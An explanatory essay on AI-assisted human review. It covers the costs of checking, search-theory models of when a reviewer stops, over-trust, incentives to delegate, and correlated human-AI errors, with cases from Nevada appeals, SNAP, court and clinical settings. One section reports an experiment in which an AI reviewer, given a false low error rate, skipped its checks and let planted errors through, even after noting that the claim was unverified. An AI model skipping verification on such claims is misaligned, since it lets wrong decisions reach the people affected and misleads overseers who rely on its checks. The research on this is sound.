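# AI-assisted review: cheaper oversight and independent human judgment

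## What does a human reviewer add, and how does AI make review cheaper?

In AI-assisted review, a person decides whether to accept a document, calculation or decision with help from an AI tool that sorts, flags, explains or recommends. Some benefit agencies, health insurers, software teams and academic reviewers already work this way, and courts are testing it. AI systems now produce drafts far faster than people can read them, while the law often requires a person to stay responsible for the outcome. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for instance, calls for people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that such rules assume that reviewers still have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. AI tools could help supply that capacity by reducing the effort each review takes, but they may also take over the thinking that made the review worth having.

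### Three parties to one ruling

In Nevada, for example, people who dispute a decision about their unemployment benefits can appeal to the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation. A state referee holds a hearing, takes testimony and issues a written ruling within 30 days. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the department is paying for a Google-run tool that reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must then approve. The Nevada Independent's opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* describes the tool as already in use.

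Assisted review involves an AI system that produces the output, an AI assistant that helps someone check it, and a person who signs it. In Nevada, one product fills both AI roles, drafting the ruling and summarising the evidence a referee would use to check the draft. Other arrangements separate the roles. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for Los Angeles court staff who check claims filed by companies that buy unpaid debts. The plaintiff produces the work under review, and the assistant only reads it.

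Most obviously, a human reviewer can catch errors. Nevada's contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct 90 percent of the time. A tool that only just met that standard would have an error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them) of about one in ten. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The department's director told The Nevada Independent that both faults no longer occurred. The rate that matters to claimants is the escape rate, the share of all rulings that are wrong and still get through review.

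A referee may also add information or judgment that isn't in the file. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, assigns the reading, summarising and legal search to the AI and leaves the referee to assess witnesses' credibility, interpret the law and make the decision. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar division in academic peer review, where software can do the tedious checking of references, but judgment is contestable and someone has to be accountable for it.

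Some statutes now try to specify what human review requires. From January 2027, Utah will require anyone who refuses to pre-authorise a treatment on clinical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment", and will forbid them from relying solely on recommendations from another source, according to The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Under Colorado's act on automated decisions, which takes effect on the same date, meaningful human review needs someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, according to a guide from the law firm Duane Morris, *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). A reviewer can have that authority without having an independent view of the decision.

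### The accounting of one review

The value of a review is the number of errors the reviewer catches times the harm each would have caused, minus the cost of the reviewer's time and the harm done by overruling correct outputs.

Suppose the referee reviews 100 draft rulings, ten of them wrong. She spends 20 minutes on each, the middle of the 10 to 30 minutes that a DETR spokesperson gave for human review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses $40 an hour for people who check food-benefit decisions, and at that rate her 33 hours cost about $1,330. The other figures in this example are invented. She catches eight of the ten errors but makes two correct rulings wrong, and each wrong ruling costs someone $1,000. Her review prevents $8,000 of harm and causes $2,000, so it is worth about $4,670 after her pay. An assistant that halved her time would save about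 $670, but if she then caught seven errors instead of eight, the extra $1,000 of harm would exceed the saving.

Payroll records include the time reviewers spend, but the errors they miss usually go unrecorded. An agency that judges an AI assistant by minutes saved is therefore measuring only what is easy to measure.

Reviewers can also wrongly overrule many sound decisions, which is easy to overlook. Worledge and colleagues asked 66 law students to review debt cases, half the reviews with their assistant and half without. Of the 204 unaided reviews, 11 were of cases with a defect serious enough to bar judgment altogether. The unaided students rejected 73 percent of those cases and 18 percent of the cases with no such defect, or about eight defective cases and 35 sound ones. With the assistant, students rejected roughly nine defective cases and 17 sound ones. Eleven defective cases are too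 few to show much about catching errors, but the drop in false alarms, which a count of caught errors alone would have missed, rests on far more cases.

The harm from an error that review misses depends on how easily someone can undo it. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), an article in the law journal Fordham IPLJ, notes that a Nevada district court may not substitute its own judgment for the appeal referee's. A mistake that the referee signs is therefore hard to reverse. Where errors are rare and do little harm, checking may not be worth anyone's time; *Counting the Bandages* (2026) derives the error rate below which it is not worthwhile.

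### Five levels of assistance

Naito divides the work of reviewing one item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement the reviewer is reading (a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation) and so which standard applies to it. Judgment means applying that standard, and response is whatever follows, such as drafting a reasoned refusal. Before triage, someone also has to choose which items to open and find the evidence. AI assistants can take over any of these tasks. The five levels below are ordered by how much of the work the assistant takes over, and a single product often combines several.

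Level 1 is sorting cases by risk, which spares reviewers from choosing which cases to check. Chohlas-Wood simulated it for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, where from October 2027 states whose payment error rate is 6 percent or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. A statistical model trained on past audits estimates each household's chance of a payment error from details such as income, household size and rent, and reviewers start with the highest-risk cases. The ranking doesn't show where in the file the error is, so the reviewer still has to search for it. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a reviewer takes ten minutes to check each part of the file and has a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing any error there.

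A system that sorts AI output for review can also discard some of it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents a filter for AI-generated solutions to hard mathematics problems. Compared with simple voting among AI checks, under the same tight limit on discarding valid solutions, the filter cut the number of invalid solutions that reached human reviewers by 46 percent on average. The drawback is that no person reads what the filter rejects. Sorting also requires some signal of which outputs need review. In the tests of AI tools for regulated firms in *The Checking Problem* (2026), reviewers had to read all the output of a tool that gave no signal of its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced that to 49 percent, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

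At level 2 the assistant fetches evidence and the reviewer decides what it means. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by adding pieces of an AI fact-checker's output one at a time for people rating the accuracy of AI-written sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI's own confidence was lowest, unaided raters were right 69.3 percent of the time. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, and they did no worse than unaided raters when the AI's own verdict, which they did not see, was wrong. This small gain disappeared in a later round with more practised raters.

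At Level 3, the AI flags suspected errors so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. In Chohlas-Wood's design, a language model would compare the documents in a SNAP file with what the caseworker entered and point the reviewer to mismatches, such as a wage that differs from the pay stub. The reviewer confirms or dismisses each flag. Chohlas-Wood assumes that each flag takes five minutes to review, that four flags in five are real errors, and that the reviewer has an 80 percent chance of correcting a real error. The model can't flag a job the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the file hints at it. The assistant's blind spot is the share of errors that it never flags and that a reviewer guided by it therefore doesn't find. In the simulation, flags alone brought California's error rate under 6 percent with about a tenth of the staff time that risk sorting needed. In Massachusetts,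 however, no detectable errors were left to flag while the state was still above the threshold.

At level 4, the AI recommends a verdict and gives reasons, so the reviewer only has to agree or disagree instead of forming the first judgment. For each legal requirement, the Los Angeles assistant marks the case "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and adds a short explanation, with quotations linked to the pages they come from. These citations keep the level 2 material in view, but they may not be enough to keep the reviewer's judgment independent. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, the raters did significantly better than unaided people where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

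At Level 5, the tool fills in the decision for signature, as Nevada's does. This removes the response, in Naito's sense, because the referee no longer writes the ruling. Some of that writing is clerical, but a referee who has to explain in her own words why a claimant loses will sometimes realize partway through that the reasons do not hold. A referee given a finished draft loses that chance and can only read it and object, or sign it.

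### Why the second checker has to fail differently

Suppose a draft ruling overlooks a doctor's letter because the software never retrieved it, a kind of fault DETR found in testing. A referee who works from the software's summary won't see the letter either, and will sign. A second AI tool that reads the same incomplete file will probably agree too, and the three approvals will give no more reason to trust the ruling than the first did. A referee who remembers the claimant mentioning the letter at the hearing will notice that it is missing and stop before signing.

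An independent reviewer forms a judgment that the AI did not supply, so she can make different mistakes from the AI and catch errors it missed. A human reviewer is not independent in this sense if everything she knows about the case came through the AI. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) applies the same point to science, warning that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence. Naito makes a related argument against the proposal that AI should verify AI. The verifier is also fallible, so someone has to verify it, and a person who approves work based only on the verifier's result certifies something that nobody with responsibility has examined.

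A second checker can improve review even if it is less accurate overall than the first. Jain and colleagues' AI rated 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, against 80.6 percent for the majority vote of unaided human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people 71.3 percent. Sending just those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3 percent. The people helped because they and the AI tended to make mistakes on different sentences. The more often both miss the same errors, the less the second check adds, and if the people had made all the same mistakes as the AI, they would have added nothing.

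Independence between checkers comes in degrees. Even if a human referee and a language model never communicate, the same forged letter can fool both. Independence can also decline gradually and unintentionally, as when a reviewer opens the original file less often each month.

### Does the saving hold up?

The case for AI-assisted review is strongest where cases would otherwise get hardly any review. In Los Angeles, court staff manually check up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. A plaintiff can win a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average some 55 pages. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, but an audit found six with defects that should have barred judgment. Because the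 court's review missed all six, it provided little independent judgment for an AI assistant to weaken. Students who used an assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They were novices with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the size of the gain may be different for the court's own staff.

Making checks easier can also lead people to check more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a programmer who skims a long code change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, and cites experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewers who worked through the flags in order of risk and then searched the unflagged cases brought 26 of 27 high-error jurisdictions under the threshold. Sorting by risk alone brought 25 under it, at about seven times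 the labour cost in the median jurisdiction. These simulated results depend on assumed detection rates and review times, since nobody has yet shown that a language model can find SNAP errors as reliably as the simulation assumes.

Nevada's figures for unemployment appeals raise doubts about how much time AI-assisted review saves. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while the process without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35, so the simplest appeals would take longer than before. The time savings come from complex appeals, and they depend on a referee being able to check in half an hour what would have taken her hours to work out. That is plausible for files where reading and typing took up much of the time, but for others it means that she has examined less. The headline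 of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* states bluntly that the saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". DETR's award submission claims that turnaround fell by up to 75 percent, but the department reported that figure itself, and later coverage describes a tool still being tested on old appeals.

Software engineers have met the same problem. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, defines the oversight burden as the effort of inspecting, validating, repairing and integrating what an AI produces, and argues that using AI becomes a net loss once that effort exceeds the time saved. His evidence is eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners. They show that the complaint is common among practitioners, but give little indication of how often oversight takes more time than the AI saves.

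Much of the disagreement depends on whether the assistant makes it easier to check a decision or to accept one. Evidence and flags make checking easier. A recommended verdict or a finished draft does too, if it comes with citations, but it makes accepting even easier, because the reviewer can just glance at it and sign. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the design rule as "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance", which is hard to meet when acceptance takes almost no effort. The usual statistics would not reveal a failure to meet it. Nevada counts a ruling as correct when state workers deem it correct, so if referees began to sign more readily, the tool's success rate would go up.

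## If checking becomes cheaper, do fewer errors get through?

A reviewer who can check a decision faster may use the time she gains to finish sooner or to look harder. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo works out what she would do if she wanted to minimize the time she spends checking plus the time other people spend undoing the errors she misses. In most cases she would both finish sooner and look harder, and fewer errors would get through. That result can reverse if she doesn't know how often the AI is wrong or doesn't value other people's time as much as her own.

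### Checking as a search

Lijo's model uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for something hidden. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), the field began during the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked on anti-submarine warfare, and searchers later used it to look for a hydrogen bomb lost in the Mediterranean in 1966. In Koopman's basic case, a searcher wanders over an area at random. Engler, in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (1970), derives the chance of missing the target by dividing the searcher's path into many short stretches, each with the same small chance of passing close enough to detect it. The chance of missing the target on every stretch shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer, but it never reaches zero because a random path keeps crossing ground it has already covered.

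Lijo replaces the searcher with a reviewer and the submarine with an error in a draft. The detection time, κ (kappa), is the average time the reviewer needs to find an existing error. Her chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, she finds 63 percent of errors within 5 minutes and 86 percent within 10. She finds 63 percent of the remaining errors in each further 5 minutes.

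The exponential formula describes some reviews better than others. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" elsewhere, and Engler gives mine prospecting and oil exploration as examples. The formula fits better when a reviewer is judging whether a legal argument holds up, where thinking for longer may always turn up something, than when a reviewer is comparing nine figures with nine sources, a task that can be finished.

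### When to stop looking

Let q be the error rate, c the minutes someone spends dealing with an escaped error, and R the minutes the reviewer needs to repair one she catches. Each catch saves c − R minutes. She finds a remaining error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, so after V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking therefore saves q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ minutes on average. She should keep checking as long as this saving is more than one minute.

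The two are equal when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to κ/(c − R), which Lijo writes as q†. Solving for V gives the best checking time, κ·ln(q/q†). If the AI's error rate is already below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, so she shouldn't check at all. Lijo credits this mathematics to Koopman (1957), who studied how to divide a search among several places, where a place unlikely enough to hold the target gets no effort.

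Suppose a referee reviews draft rulings of which 5 percent are wrong. The other values are the ones Lijo uses for illustration, with a detection time of 5 minutes, 10 minutes to repair an error and 600 minutes to undo one that escapes. At first, each minute of checking saves an average of 5.9 minutes. She stops after 8.9 minutes, when the share of rulings that are still wrong has fallen to q†, which is 5/590 or about 0.85 percent, and another minute would save only about as much time as it takes. Per ruling, she spends 8.9 minutes checking and an average of 0.4 minutes on repairs, and other people spend an average of 5.1 minutes on the errors that escape. The total is 14.4 minutes, compared with 30 if she signed every ruling unread.

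The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula for q†. The referee stops when the remaining errors are too rare to be worth looking for, and that threshold depends only on how fast she finds errors and how much harm they do. If the AI's error rate fell from 20 percent to 5 percent, she would reach the threshold after 8.9 minutes instead of 15.8, and just as many wrong rulings would get through. A better AI reduces the escape rate only once its error rate is below 0.85 percent, when she doesn't check at all.

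The escape rate is exactly constant only under Lijo's assumptions. If the referee stops at the first error she finds instead of reading for a set time, the escape rate is 0.60 percent when the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time and 0.84 percent when it is wrong 2 percent of the time, so slightly more errors get through with a better AI. The escape rate also varies when the detection curve has a different shape. The model also leaves out false alarms, although reducing them was the assistant's clearer benefit in the Los Angeles debt cases.

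### What a faster search buys

If an assistant cuts the referee's detection time from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold q† falls to 1/590, or 0.17 percent. She checks each ruling for 3.4 minutes instead of 8.9, and a fifth as many errors escape. The average total falls from 14.4 minutes per ruling to 4.9. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Rulings wrong before review | Checking time, unaided | Escape rate, unaided | Checking time, assisted | Escape rate, assisted |
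|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 4.8 min | 0.17% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 3.4 min | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 1.8 min | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 1.1 min | 0.17% |

When the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time or less, the assisted referee spends longer on each ruling than the unaided one. Checking takes less effort with the AI's help, so it is worth her while to look for errors she would otherwise have left alone.

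This is the strongest case for AI-assisted review. In the model, when checking gets faster, the escape rate falls in proportion to the detection time, while a more accurate AI mostly just saves time. An agency would therefore get fewer wrong rulings from a better checking tool than from a better drafting tool. This assumes, however, that the assistant speeds up the search without hiding anything. Any errors in its blind spot would escape on top of the 0.17 percent, however long she looked.

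### Believing the AI is better than it is

Over-trust means believing that an AI errs less often than it does. Suppose the AI errs m times as often as the referee believes. She stops checking when she thinks the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to q†, but the chance is actually m times q†, so m times as many errors escape. She saves κ·ln m minutes of checking but loses κ(m − 1) minutes to the additional errors, after subtracting the repairs she didn't have to make. Her net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per ruling.

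With a detection time of 5 minutes, a referee who believes the AI is twice as reliable as it is saves 3.5 minutes of checking but adds 5 minutes later. If she overrates it tenfold, she believes that 0.5 percent of rulings are wrong, which is below her threshold of 0.85 percent. She therefore signs without checking, and the average total rises from 14.4 minutes to 30, although her time sheet would show about nine fewer minutes per ruling. The opposite mistake wastes much less time. A referee who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses 7 minutes per ruling, all of it in unnecessary checking.

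An assistant could change what the referee believes as well as how fast she searches. If it cut her detection time to 1 minute but led her to overrate the drafting AI fivefold, errors would escape in 0.85 percent of rulings, the same as when she worked carefully without it. If she overrated the AI tenfold, the figure would be 1.7 percent, twice the unaided rate. The average total would still fall from 14.4 minutes to 11.6, because she would spend barely a minute on each ruling. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

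Lijo proposes a single number for trade-offs of this kind, the break-even error cost, which is the time saved per decision divided by the increase in the escape rate. The assisted referee who overrates the AI tenfold saves 7.9 minutes per ruling, counting repairs, and lets through 0.85 more wrong rulings per hundred, so her break-even is about 930 minutes. If she kept working this way, the assistant would be worth having only where a wrong ruling takes less than about 15 hours to put right. An agency can measure both parts of the ratio if someone audits a sample of finished decisions made with and without the assistant. It can then compare the result with its own estimate of the damage from a wrong decision.

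Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 percent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6 percent of the time and took 30.9 minutes. The AI therefore saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes, not much longer than the task itself took. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have known it was unreliable but thought an experimental task didn't deserve much checking.

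### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction by controlling both the error rate and what the reviewer was told about it. He had an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all, taken from company filings published after the models' training data was collected. In some briefs Lijo planted one wrong figure, such as a number from another period or another company. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong.

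When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of these reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews at an error rate of 2 percent, and everything in every review at 10 percent and above. The average amount of checking followed Lijo's formula, but individual reviews did not. These reviews also didn't really test the prediction of a constant escape rate, because a brief has only nine lines to look up and no errors escaped when the reviewer checked them all.

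The over-trust result was clearer. Lijo used 40 drafts, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer always looked something up and let no errors through. When the prompt put the rate at 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine wrong figures got through. By the prompt's time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. In a third round, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer remarked that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and seven wrong figures got through. Across all three rounds, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it opened a line that exposed it, so the errors got through because it looked up less.

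Lijo, the sole author, prepared this preprint with substantial help from Claude. It tests one AI model with the costs written into its instructions. It has no data on people, who rarely know what an escaped error costs and may not do the calculation even when they know. Lijo fixed his hypotheses and analysis before the main run but did not submit them to an outside registry. He also lists as untested the prediction that making outputs easier to check reduces both escaped errors and total time, the prediction that matters most for assisted review.

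To avoid over-trusting an AI, a reviewer needs to estimate its error rate, and for a good AI that takes a lot of auditing. If she checks a run of drafts and finds them all correct, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below roughly three divided by the number of drafts. In the running example, she would need 352 correct drafts of the same kind to justify not checking. The assistant lowers her threshold for skipping review to 0.17 percent, so with it she would need about 1,770. The drafting model in the experiment made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which was enough to justify skipping review at a threshold of 4.5 percent.

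### When someone else pays for the error

So far, the careful referee has treated the ten hours of work an escaped error causes other people as if she had to do it herself. Few jobs are arranged that way, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that even a well-meaning reviewer may rationally skim when the consequences of a miss feel remote. If the unaided referee counts only a tenth of that time, 60 minutes instead of 600, her threshold rises to 10 percent. Because the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, she signs everything unread, even though she judges the risk correctly. The assistant also helps in this case by lowering her threshold to 2 percent. She then checks for just under a minute, and the escape rate falls from 5 percent to 2 percent.

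*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this gap between worker and employer into a model where the worker chooses how often to hand a task to the AI, as well as how much effort to put into verifying its output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand and may get it wrong herself. She weighs her own reward for success and penalty for failure against her effort. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

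For any given amount of verification, her gain or loss from delegating is proportional to how often she delegates. If she gains from handing over one task in ten, she gains ten times as much from handing over all of them. So she either does everything by hand or delegates everything, and a tiny change in her abilities or in the AI can make her switch from one to the other.

In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, a worker is right 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI alone is right 65 percent of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer, who bears 30 percent of the burden of her effort. If a task takes her 1 unit of effort by hand, delegating it without verifying would save that unit but lose her 1.4 units through the AI's extra mistakes. She therefore delegates only if she is good enough at catching those mistakes,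 which for her means scoring at least about 0.35 on the model's scale of verification ability. A worker just below that threshold does everything by hand and is right 75 percent of the time, while a worker at 0.36 delegates everything, catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors and is right 74.3 percent of the time.

The second worker is better at checking than the first and slightly better off, but her employer gets less from her. Delegation benefits the employer only when her verification ability is above about 0.39. Below that level, getting better at checking can leave the employer worse off, because she may start delegating before she can verify well enough to make up for the AI's mistakes. An assistant that makes checking a little easier could have the same effect on someone who still works by hand.

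A slower worker, for whom a task costs 2 units by hand, gains from delegating to the AI even if she doesn't check its work. If her verification ability is below about 0.17, even a little checking would leave her worse off, so she passes on whatever the AI produces. Her success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent, which leaves her 0.6 units better off and her employer 2 units worse off. She understands the AI well and is responding to her incentives. In Huang and colleagues' basic model, the amount of checking rises smoothly from zero as ability passes this point. It jumps instead when a little checking finds almost no errors, for example because a reviewer has to read the whole file before she can spot any.

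A better AI can also lower quality. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, and a person who is poor at verifying spends 1 unit of effort on each task she does by hand. Delegating now loses her only 0.7 units through the AI's mistakes, which is less than the effort it saves, so she stops working by hand and delegates without verifying. Her success rate falls from 75 percent to 70. Wrongly believing that the AI has improved has a similar effect, as does a time limit too tight for working by hand.

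These losses persist under most of the alternative assumptions that Huang and colleagues try. For example, if the cost of delegating rises the more a worker does it, some workers delegate only part of their work and the jumps become gradual changes. Some still delegate when their employer would rather they didn't. Paying people for verification they can document reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Workers who are slow at the task but good at checking gain most, while fast workers who check badly can fall below the employer's standard.

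How common such workers are is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues have very little data. They chose the model's values to make the thresholds visible. They also show how to estimate some of the quantities from real records, using one clinician who read X-rays with and without AI. Alone, the clinician matched the expert labels in full on 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as a way to fit the model, not as a test of it.

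## How much is a human check worth when human and AI miss the same errors?

The models of checking described so far give each reviewer a single detection time or skill level, as if every error were equally easy to find. But a referee may spot a wrong date in seconds and never notice that a ruling rests on the wrong exception to a rule. If the AI tends to make the second kind of error, her review catches fewer errors than her average performance suggests.

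### Why the two rates don't simply multiply

Suppose an AI gets 5 percent of draft rulings wrong and the referee misses 20 percent of errors. Multiplying the two suggests that 1 percent of rulings will be wrong and uncaught, but that is right only if the AI's errors are no harder to spot than errors in general. Software engineers relied on a similar assumption when they ran several separately written versions of a program and expected them to rarely fail together. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why joint failures should be more common than this assumption implies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their argument to pairs in which one party produces the work and the other checks it.

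Let b be the chance that the AI gets a particular case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. Both vary from case to case. If nothing except the case itself links the AI's mistake to the reviewer's miss, the chance that an error gets through on that case is b × t. Averaging over all cases gives:

escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance of b and t

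The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same cases, and zero if either is the same for every case. To see why it is usually positive, suppose that whatever makes a case harder for the AI also makes its errors harder for the reviewer to see. Then the harder of any two cases has both the higher b and the higher t, so the difference in b times the difference in t can't be negative. The covariance is half the average of that product over all pairs of cases, so it can't be negative either.

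The invented figures below have the same averages as before, 5 percent and 20 percent, but one draft in five is hard for both the AI and the referee.

| Drafts | Share of all drafts | AI gets wrong | Referee misses | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 80% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 17% | 60% | 10.2% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 20% | 2.2% |

The escape rate, which is how often both parties fail on the same case, is 2.2 percent instead of the 1 percent expected if they failed independently. Ghanem calls the ratio of these two rates the coincident-failure ratio, which here is 2.2. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong, and the referee catches 28 of them, instead of the 40 her employer would have expected if the failures were independent.

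The ratio also equals the referee's miss rate on the AI's own errors (44 percent here) divided by her miss rate on errors planted evenly across the drafts (20 percent). An agency that tests its referees only with planted errors would therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they catch. The share of the AI's errors that a referee catches is 1 minus the product of the ratio and her miss rate on planted errors. If she misses 20 percent of planted errors, she catches 80 percent of the AI's errors at a ratio of 1 and none at a ratio of 5.

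In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running a million tests on each of 27 independently written programs. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the programs failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. He also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. All of these programs did the same job in parallel, which isn't quite the same as one party reading another's work. The experiments support the mechanism but don't provide a ratio that an agency could use for its own reviewers.

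The ratio can also fall below 1 if the reviewer is strongest where the AI is weakest. Suppose the referee missed only 10 percent of errors on the hard drafts, perhaps because those cases depended on testimony she had heard in person, and 22.5 percent on the straightforward ones. Her average miss rate would still be 20 percent, but the escape rate would be 0.7 percent. Littlewood and Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's work, showed that deliberately using different methods can make shared misses rarer than they would be if the two sets of misses were independent.

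Overlap also affects how much an agency gains from a better AI. Suppose a new version of the drafting tool makes no mistakes on straightforward drafts and as many as before on hard ones. Its error rate falls by about a third, from 5 percent to 3.4 percent, but the escape rate falls only from 2.2 percent to 2.0 percent. The referee now catches 40 percent of the errors instead of 56 percent, although her ability hasn't changed. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift", a term they also use for cases where users gradually learn to defer to the tool.

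### An audit of shared errors

An organisation can measure the overlap in errors before it buys an AI tool. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do so on their own cases. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the AI on the same information and scores both against a reference standard it chose beforehand. Each case falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the AI is wrong, or both are wrong.

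In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0 percent of cases, only the AI in 6.0 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5 percent and the AI's is 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases (9.5 percent of 7.5 percent). The audit's rate of 1.5 percent is 2.1 times that.

This AI can still be useful with a ratio of 2.1. The clinicians are wrong on 95 cases, and the AI is right on 80 of those, compared with about 88 if the errors were independent. The ratio would have been 10.5 if the clinicians had also made every error the AI made. A hospital needs the four counts to see how many errors the AI could help correct, because the ratio only measures how much the hospital would underestimate shared errors by multiplying the two error rates.

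Two equally accurate AI tools can differ in value if one shares more errors with clinicians. Suppose each tool is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases. The first is wrong on 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, so it can help correct at most 15. The second is wrong on only ten of those 95, so it could help correct up to 85. But the second tool is also wrong on 90 cases that the clinicians would have got right, compared with 20 for the first, so it is worth more only if clinicians can tell which of its disagreements to accept. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to an independent second clinician, which would mean 35 extra reviews with the first tool and 175 with the second.

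These audits need to be large because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence, which in their example is about seven in 1,000 cases. Chance could easily produce four or ten, so the hospital can be confident that the true rate is under the limit only if it finds two or fewer. A clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass 3 percent of 1,000-case audits and 60 percent of 20,000-case audits. The most serious errors are even rarer, and a hospital would want a stricter limit for them.

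An audit like this measures what the AI could contribute if clinicians used it well. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians who can see the AI's answers. They know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own cases, so the evidence on overlap comes from research datasets.

### How much people and AI overlap

The largest comparison is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for doctors and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted there. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five.

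Individual physicians missed the diagnosis altogether in 49 percent of cases, and the language models missed it in 34 to 54 percent. When a model missed it, a physician listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, compared with the 51 percent expected if the errors were independent. The coincident-failure ratio is about 1.3 to 1.4, so the errors overlapped, but physicians still caught many of the diagnoses that the AI missed.

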